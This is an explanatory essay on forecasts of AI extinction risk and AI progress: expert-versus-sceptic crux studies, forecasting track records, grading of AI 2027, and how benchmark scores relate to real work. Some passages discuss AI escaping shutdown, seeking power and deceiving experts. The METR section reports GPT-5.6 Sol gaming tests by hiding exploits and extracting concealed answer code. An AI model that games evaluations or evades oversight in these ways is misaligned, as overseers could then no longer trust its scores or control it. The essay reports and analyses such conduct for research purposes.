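The sceptics came from the Institute's 2022 tournament, where each had given extinction from AI by 2100 a probability below 1% and had argued the case well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, the Institute sought people it expected to give a probability above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Because the Institute chose people for their disagreement, the gap between the groups is not evidence of how common either view is.

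The study defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than Carlsmith did. It counted only extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. A permanent AI government over billions of people would not count.

| Group | Median hours | Median risk by 2100, at the start | At the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
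| Sceptics | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 31 | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to the political response to AI risk that spring, just after the release of GPT-4, rather than to their opponents' arguments. Small shifts are common in adversarial collaborations. When *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had tried one whether anyone's beliefs had changed, about 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

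The groups disagreed about how likely AI was to kill most of humanity, not only about whether anyone would survive. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1%.

Misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap either. At the end, each side summarised the other's best arguments in terms close to the other side's own. However, the sceptics' summaries left out the concerned participants' argument that survival requires many things to go right, an objection that Carlsmith's reviewer also raised.

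### How the study measured a crux

Participants and staff thought of about 250 possible cruxes. The Institute turned 33 of them into questions about events before 2030, for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and gave four questions about an hour each. For every question, a participant estimated the probability of the event, *C*, and the probability of existential catastrophe, *U*, if the event happened. The probability of catastrophe if it did not happen follows from those answers, because the two cases must average out to the participant's overall estimate:

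P(U) = P(C) × P(U, if C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U, if not C)

The study illustrates this with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the risk at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. If it did not, her estimate would have to be:

(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) ÷ 0.65 ≈ 15.7%

A question is worth more to Alice if she expects the answer to remove more of her uncertainty. One can measure uncertainty about a probability *p* as H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is zero when she is certain and largest at 50%. With natural logarithms, Alice starts at 0.5004 and expects to end at:

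0.35 × 0.5930 + 0.65 × 0.4345 ≈ 0.4900

The answer would remove only about 2.1% of her uncertainty, but that would have been enough to rank the question among the concerned group's best.

A second measure compares two people. The study's best question for narrowing the gap asked whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". Two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, answered as follows:

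| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at the outset | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Probability of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if it comes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Averaging their two probabilities for the finding (the study takes the geometric mean of the odds) gives 22.17%. The gap they should expect after learning the answer is therefore:

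0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

So answering the best question in the study would bring this pair only about one percentage point closer. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction at 5.35%. The gap would narrow only if METR did not find these abilities, because Yael would then worry less. If METR found them, Yael would become much more worried and Blake would barely move, so they would disagree more. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, raising their estimate of the risk tenfold to 1%, but thought METR had only a 1% chance of finding them.

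### Progress in capabilities was a weak crux

This table gives the share of uncertainty that the answer to each question would remove for the median member of each group.

| Question, to be settled by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Have at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk? | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Have two major powers declared war on each other for at least a year? | 2.04% | 0.00% |
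| Is there a theoretical solution to alignment that careful thinkers accept? | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Has METR found the abilities described above? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Has the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 reached 5%? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Do top superforecasters give over 90% to a technology able to cause extinction existing by 2100? | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| AI coding | 0.48% | 0.00% |
| AI solving new mathematical problems | 0.29% | 0.00% |
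| AI writing academic articles and popular apps alone | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| US economic growth averaging at least 4% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The coding result is easy to understand because both groups expected the event. The concerned group gave it a 65% chance and the sceptics 70%. The sceptics also gave new mathematics a higher probability, 20% against the concerned group's 10%, so a success there would count slightly in their favour as forecasters of AI progress.

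The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment. A theoretical solution to alignment would have cut the group's median estimate from 25% to 2%, but the median sceptic's estimate would not have changed. Sceptics cared more about whether the means of killing everyone would exist and whether AI systems would demonstrably seek power in harmful ways. Many doubted that AI systems would do so by default and gave little weight to theoretical arguments to the contrary. Each group's best question was whether people like themselves had changed their minds, presumably because such people would have seen something convincing.

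These results do not show that capabilities are irrelevant. None of these questions was very informative, and with eleven people in each group, only a few of the rankings held up once the study allowed for chance. Capabilities also mattered more when they suggested that AI was improving itself. The second-best question for narrowing the gap was whether the computing power needed for the best performance on a leading benchmark would fall a hundredfold within a month. A longer-range question, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, was the most informative of all for the concerned group, at 8.93%. Ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that an economy growing that fast must have learned to control powerful AI.

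The sceptics' low estimates also limited how much they could expect to learn. The percentages in the table account for this by giving what each person expected to learn from a question as a share of the most that person could learn.

### Closer over a thousand years

Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. They disagreed about what would follow and how soon. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them answered "never".

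At one participant's suggestion, the Institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The rows do not add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. Part of the agreement comes from counting outcomes far milder than extinction. Still, the table shows that many sceptics did not dismiss the danger, and one told the others, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

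The sceptics expected a long delay for several reasons. Some important tasks might still need people after AI had mastered most others, as happened with self-driving cars. Physical abilities might lag behind cognitive ones, and societies might decline to deploy powerful systems widely. The sceptics also started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. A very fast transition would be direct evidence against the sceptics' dates.

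### The same dispute on a podcast

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the points of division in existing interviews rather than bringing people together. They used 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast released from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's statements about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third combined the results. The models sorted the premises into definitions, present facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and values, and added unstated premises that a guest's argument needed.

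The corpus held 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The models paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker and found direct disagreement in 7,526 of 9,182 pairs. They then searched for the "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
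|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the state of present technology. They differ over whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many well-behaved AI systems could make it possible to recover from a catastrophic failure. LeCun also cites the history of countermeasures to new technology, but Yampolskiy thinks that history is no guide when there is no second chance.

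Like the Institute's study, this one found little moral conflict, but neither was well suited to detecting it. The Institute asked mainly for probabilities. Podcast guests often leave their values unstated, so the language models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. The sorting of disagreements still relies heavily on the models' judgement.

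The 7,526 pairs are also less varied than their number suggests, because they reuse the same 193 arguments, though Koçak and colleagues allow for this in their margins of error. One host chose the guests. The method pairs arguments made as much as eight years apart, so some of the disagreement over forecasts may exist only because one guest spoke before ChatGPT and the other after it.

### Questions that events can now answer

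Most of the Institute's questions run to 2030, but a question can resolve "yes" before its deadline. The nine below can already be judged, at least provisionally. The last two columns give each group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens.

| What must happen by 2030 | Probability: concerned | Probability: sceptics | Risk if so: concerned | Risk if so: sceptics |
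|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar project concludes that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside tests | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| A leading model seeks power in a significant, concrete case that demonstrates an ability to deceive human experts over a sustained period | 15% | 5% | 18% | 0.22% |
| Developers try to disable or destroy their own system, costing at least $10 million, after it seeks power, for example by hacking or by taking large amounts of computing power on its own initiative | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.20% |
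| At least four peer-reviewed examples show models in different domains independently adopting subgoals that serve almost any aim | 65% | 14% | 21% | 0.15% |
| An AI, unasked, writes AI software that is better at writing AI software, and deploys it without permission | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.21% |
| The computing power needed for the best performance on a major field's most-used benchmark falls a hundredfold within a month | 15% | 2% | 32% | 0.30% |
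| AI alone writes five review articles in journals in the top half by impact, and five apps that reach Apple's top ten | 20% | 5% | 21% | 0.20% |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.10% |
| Yearly corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 12% | 5% | 10% | 0.05% |

Some of these conditions are stricter than they look. An AI system hacking a company could help to meet the third condition, but only if the system's developers then tried to disable or destroy it. The first condition would still not be met until an evaluator concluded that leading models have all three abilities.

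Readers cannot simply add up the rows, because several of the events would tend to occur together and the Institute did not ask how participants would react to a combination. People also do not reliably predict their own reactions. Concerned participants often said that particular policies would barely change their estimates, yet some lowered them substantially within weeks because policymakers had begun to pay attention. When the Institute asked what the risk would be if two AI-caused disasters with rising death tolls happened, the concerned group's median answer was 37% after about ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour.

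## Has AI advanced as fast as forecast?

AI systems have improved faster than most forecasters expected, but somewhat more slowly than *AI 2027* described. The forecasts whose dates have passed concern test scores, revenue and similar quantities. They show how well people judge the pace of AI, but no forecast of extinction has reached its date yet.

### The tournament's record

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered 172 questions, and by mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of them. Four of those 38 were about results that AI systems later achieved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to each result, and the last column divides the experts' figure by the superforecasters'.

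| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
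| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups gave each of these results less than a 50% chance, but the superforecasters gave lower chances than the experts. Each ratio is a likelihood ratio in favour of the experts as judges of AI progress. The four results are not independent, because the same advances in language models raised all four scores. The combined evidence is therefore probably closer in strength to a single row than to the product of the four ratios, which is about 65.

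The AI experts may also have done better than the superforecasters partly because specialists expect their own field to move quickly. In climate technology, that expectation made the tournament's experts less accurate than the superforecasters. The climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air was 0.60 million tonnes a year, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

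Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still no more accurate than the extended trend.

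The Institute also checked whether participants' accuracy was related to their views of long-term risk. It sorted them into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is a weak test, because only some of the 38 questions were about AI and all of them had short deadlines. But the result doesn't support using the superforecasters' track record as a reason to believe their low estimate of extinction risk, or using the experts' better guesses about AI as a reason to believe theirs.

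More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The likelihood ratio will favour the experts by a factor of 9 if he does, but the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 (0.99 ÷ 0.91) if he does not.

### What worried forecasters expected of 2025

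In December 2024 the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, began collecting forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results together with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The 421 respondents expected advanced AI much sooner than most people do. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The survey therefore tests how well people with roughly that outlook predict the near future.

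| Quantity | When forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; a human expert's reference score is 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
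| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Respondents' forecasts were close on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI was puzzled by the overestimate and doubted that faulty questions explained it, but OpenAI's February 2026 audit of the benchmark makes that explanation more plausible. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would have scored about 84%. The faulty tests therefore probably made progress look somewhat slower than it was.

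The revenue forecast was the largest miss. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, since the three companies' revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew about 4.8-fold. People who expected AI to transform the world within years still underestimated its revenue growth. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

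Respondents also underestimated the chance of a change that bears more directly on the danger. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and OpenAI did. Many had reasoned that models would struggle to invent new threats. That may have been right, but the "high" rating also covers meaningful help to people with only basic training, which respondents had not expected models to provide so soon.

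Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. Epoch AI's explanation is that two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when machines will do all human work, because one thinks the tests are less informative. It gives Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil as an example.

Ajeya Cotra came third among the 421. She then published her forecasts for the end of 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and actual results have already exceeded some of them. Her median for the combined annualized revenue of the same three companies was $110 billion. In July 2026 Reuters reported more than $65 billion for Anthropic, and by September Axios was reporting about $70 billion for OpenAI. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, but their combined figures exceed her median by about $25 billion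 without counting xAI.

Cotra also thought AI would probably still be unable to write from scratch a paper that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. She expected roughly four in five predictions of that kind to be right. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs a computer can check. If any of them would pass review at such a journal or conference, her prediction was wrong. Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has held up better. She expected a top score of 169 by December, and Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 167 in September.

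### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote a detailed scenario of the future and grade it by comparing it with later events. If events follow roughly the same path at a different speed, they estimate that speed and adjust the dates. A score of 1 means that progress in some quantity since publication has matched the scenario, and 0.5 means half as much progress as the scenario predicted.

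The AI Futures Project published the first results in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, but in the scenario the leading company reached that value by June. In the scenario, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of the one predicted.

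Progress on METR's time horizon ran at 104% of the pace of a central path in the project's timelines model, but at 66% of the pace of the path the project had originally drawn on a graph, which contained an error. Averaging by category of prediction gives an overall pace of 58% to 66% of the forecast, while averaging individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project prefers the lower figures because seven of the fifteen individual predictions were about computing power.

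A pace of 65% has a simple consequence for the dates. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and has AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of the speed, this becomes:

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, and 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months

The same events would then run from about the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The project moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

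By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its grade to between 70% and 90%. Some of that increase may come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the disappointing one for SWE-bench Verified, and the computing predictions for late 2025. High grades are also easier to get early in the scenario, because its progress speeds up over time. AI could match it in 2025 and still fall behind later. In one central version of the path, models complete software tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. In early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed tasks of about four hours at that rate. Reaching 120 hours by the end of the year would take almost five doublings, less than two months apart.

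In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the original scenario with records of real research work instead of benchmarks. He estimates that AI can complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate, and calculates that the scenario overestimated real task lengths more than a hundredfold. Its writers had warned that benchmark times and real times might differ a lot. Performance on real work has also improved. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October. But grading the scenario mainly on benchmarks and revenue could overstate its accuracy if most of its later events depend on work that benchmarks do not measure.

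### Where the story matched events

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compared the plot of AI 2027 with real events a year later, and its reviewer found an "unnerving" number of parallels. FutureSearch's forecasters had helped with the original timeline estimates and had been the most cautious of the group. In the story, the model Agent-1 becomes good at hacking as a by-product of learning to program. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview's hacking abilities had emerged in much the same way. Anthropic also kept Mythos Preview from the public, as the fictional company did with one of its models.

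Other parallels are looser. In the story, the government sidelines people inside the leading company who sympathise with AI safety. In February 2026 the US defence secretary declared Anthropic itself a supply-chain risk after it refused some of the government's terms, and a judge blocked the decision. FutureSearch counts this as a match, but it could equally count as a miss, because the fictional company and the government grow closer. A story with hundreds of details will match some real events, and FutureSearch's reviewer says he cannot measure how many details were right. The review led him to move his median forecast for superhuman coding from 2032 to 2031.

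The misses concern competition, security and public opinion. The scenario gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months, but the project puts the real lead at zero to two months. China merges its AI efforts in the scenario but had not visibly done so by mid-2026. The leading companies had not reached the level of security the scenario describes, and its largest numerical error was on a survey question about how much the public cares about AI. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) found something similar in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. It rated three of the essay's eight major predictions on track, two open, two too early to judge and one clearly wrong. The wrong prediction, that openly available models would fade, is the one that matters most for the essay's argument about rivalry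 between countries.

Both works have so far predicted what models can do more accurately than how companies, governments and the public behave. *AI 2027*'s path to extinction depends on its predictions about behavior, since the fictional committee decides not to slow down because of a race with China.

### Timelines that moved both ways

Kokotajlo and Lifland initially moved their forecasts to later dates. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2030. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

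The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. These medians are for the arrival of an "automated coder", AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The main reasons for the change were that METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months, instead of every 5.5, and that coding agents were impressive in practice.

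In August they used three separate methods to predict when the automated coder would arrive, based on time horizons, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, and companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared, because he had chosen the inputs to all three by judgement. The project conceded that its members might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

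Three months later, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) updated the forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development. They use the term for the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029. In November the group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

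The biggest cause was METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues read it as a 1.7-fold acceleration, which they consider five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. Someone who fully trusted the model would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 24 to think the effect as likely as not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) may not be such strong evidence for outside readers, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues concluded that the model was wrong. That is reasonable if they never fully trusted it, but it also suggests that the next surprise could move their dates by another year in either direction.

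Their new methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Extending recent progress in research judgement gives July or September 2027, and extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. Several of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's data about itself, so they are not independent checks. Mowshowitz, who is also very worried about extinction, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many of the people who suddenly shortened their timelines should have done so months earlier.

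### What the trend lines imply

Four measures, published by METR, Epoch AI and the ARC Prize Foundation, give an idea of the recent pace.

| Measure | Earlier best | Later best |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, March 2023) | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
| ECI | 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, its hardest problems | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% on a corrected set (September 2026) |
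| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar environments that people can solve | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

The time horizon grew about 206-fold in 35 months, which is 7.7 doublings, or one every four and a half months. METR had earlier put the doubling time at about seven months for the whole period from 2019 to 2025. An extrapolation to a working month of 167 hours shows how much the choice matters. The number of doublings needed from 12 hours is:

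log₂(167 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.8

If the time horizon doubles every four months, it reaches a working month about 15 months after February 2026, in May 2027. If it doubles every seven months, it takes about 27 months, until spring 2028. If the true horizon in February was six hours, which is within METR's usual margin of error, reaching a working month takes one more doubling, which adds four or seven months. Requiring 80% success delays the date further. Mythos Preview's horizon at that success rate is four hours, which is 5.4 doublings short of a working month. At the faster rate, those doublings take about 22 months, until early 2028. All of these dates are for software tasks like METR's, not for the arrival of a superintelligence.

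Checking such an extrapolation is becoming difficult. In May 2026 METR already considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The model exploited bugs in the tests or broke their rules more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. On 20 November METR published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' (2026) *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models remain weaker where success requires judgement.

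Epoch AI declared FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated after GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that had defeated every model. The set had been nearly impossible about 14 months earlier and is now nearly useless for measuring progress. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster, though they depend heavily on how the model is run. Astra scored 99.9% with a setup that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. Fast saturation is good evidence that people underestimate how quickly AI can master a defined test, but it cannot show how far a model's abilities go beyond the test.

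Progress looks steadier on the ECI. Epoch AI found that the top score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year, and it has risen at about that rate since. Mowshowitz grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Even then, the comparison depends on the starting period, and METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

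### The slowdown of 2025 and the Metaculus dates

METR's time horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025 up to the release of GPT-5 in August, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically (Greenblatt, 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). Many observers nevertheless thought that AI was slowing down, especially after that release. Greenblatt was also disappointed that there had been no sudden leap. He had seen fairly good arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by then, and GPT-5's was about three and a half hours. Progress fell short of the most aggressive expectations, but it did not stop, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later.

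Greenblatt's later expectations were too low. According to Mowshowitz, he expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Within about a year, people who follow the subject closely have predicted both too much progress and too little.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from the public, have also moved their estimates in both directions. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates of the time until general AI, based on criteria like Metaculus's, fell from about 50 years to about five, which implies a date around 2030, counting from 2025. On 26 July 2026, however, the median date among about 1,900 Metaculus forecasters for the first general AI system was October 2032. The median for a "weakly general" system, which has easier criteria, was August 2028. If the earlier figure refers to the harder question, the forecast moved about two years later while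 benchmark scores rose sharply. The July medians predate METR's November report, so they may have changed again.

### From the right pace to the right outcome

People who expected rapid progress have earned more trust about the pace of AI than people who did not. It is tempting to extend that trust to their views on extinction, and the tournament's figures allow an estimate of how much difference this could make. Start by trusting its AI experts and superforecasters equally, then average their median probabilities of extinction by 2100, which were 3% and 0.38%. The result is 1.7%. If the experts' better record on AI counts as a likelihood ratio of 3, the weights become 75% and 25%:

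0.75 × 3% + 0.25 × 0.38% ≈ 2.3%

With the full ratio of 65, the figure is just under 3%. For extinction by 2030, it cannot exceed 0.02%, because that was the experts' estimate. Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes that skill at predicting benchmark scores carries over to predicting extinction, and the tournament found no evidence that it does.

A forecaster with a good record on AI can also think the near-term danger is low. After coming third for 2025, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026 and a 0.5% chance that humanity would irrecoverably lose control of AI by then. She thought nearly all of the risk of losing control by then would come through this automation, so her numbers implied a roughly 5% chance of losing control by the end of the year if it happened. Most of the risk she saw from such a breakthrough would either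 come after 2026 or depend on how people responded.

Forecasters who dismissed extinction because they expected AI to advance slowly should revise their forecasts. For the superforecasters, that would probably mean putting the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 1% or more, since that was their median when told to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070. The Olympiad result does not affect their other reasons for doubting that extinction will happen.

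*AI 2027* has two endings, one in which everyone dies and one with survivors, that share every event until October 2027. Even if every benchmark score, revenue figure and research speed-up in the story before that month came true exactly on time, this would not be evidence for one ending over the other.

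## Do test results carry over to real work?

AI systems achieve less in ordinary work than their test scores suggest. The gap is smallest where a computer can check the answer. In mathematics, for example, AI produced results in 2026 that surprised many mathematicians. Forecasts of extinction within years depend on AI taking over AI research. A computer can check some of that work, but other parts need an experienced person's judgement.

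### How one model can earn very different scores

Any time horizon depends on the success rate it assumes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's 50% horizon on METR's tests was 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time. Its 80% horizon on the same tests was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. Those two points fix METR's curve, so they also give a rough chance of success at other lengths:

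*b* = ln 4 ÷ ln(289 ÷ 27) ≈ 0.58

| Length of task for a skilled person | Chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The rows for 8 and 40 hours are extrapolations, and METR had little data on long tasks. Still, the table shows why people can disagree about how good the same model is. An employer who needs nearly every task done properly would not trust this model with a half-hour task. Someone who can recognise a good result and discard the rest might use it for a 40-hour task, since ten independent attempts, each with a 22% chance of success, would produce at least one success about 92% of the time. The real figure is lower, because a model may fail at the same point on each attempt.

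Cheating makes a score even harder to interpret. While testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR caught the model hiding exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden test suite, and extracting concealed source code that described the expected answer. Three ways of treating such attempts gave three very different horizons:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
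| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting it as success overstates what an employer would get, because real work rarely includes a hidden file containing the answer. Discarding the cheating attempts removes several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research.

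The harness around a model can matter more than how long the model reasons. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. With that second harness, it still scored 96.7% when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

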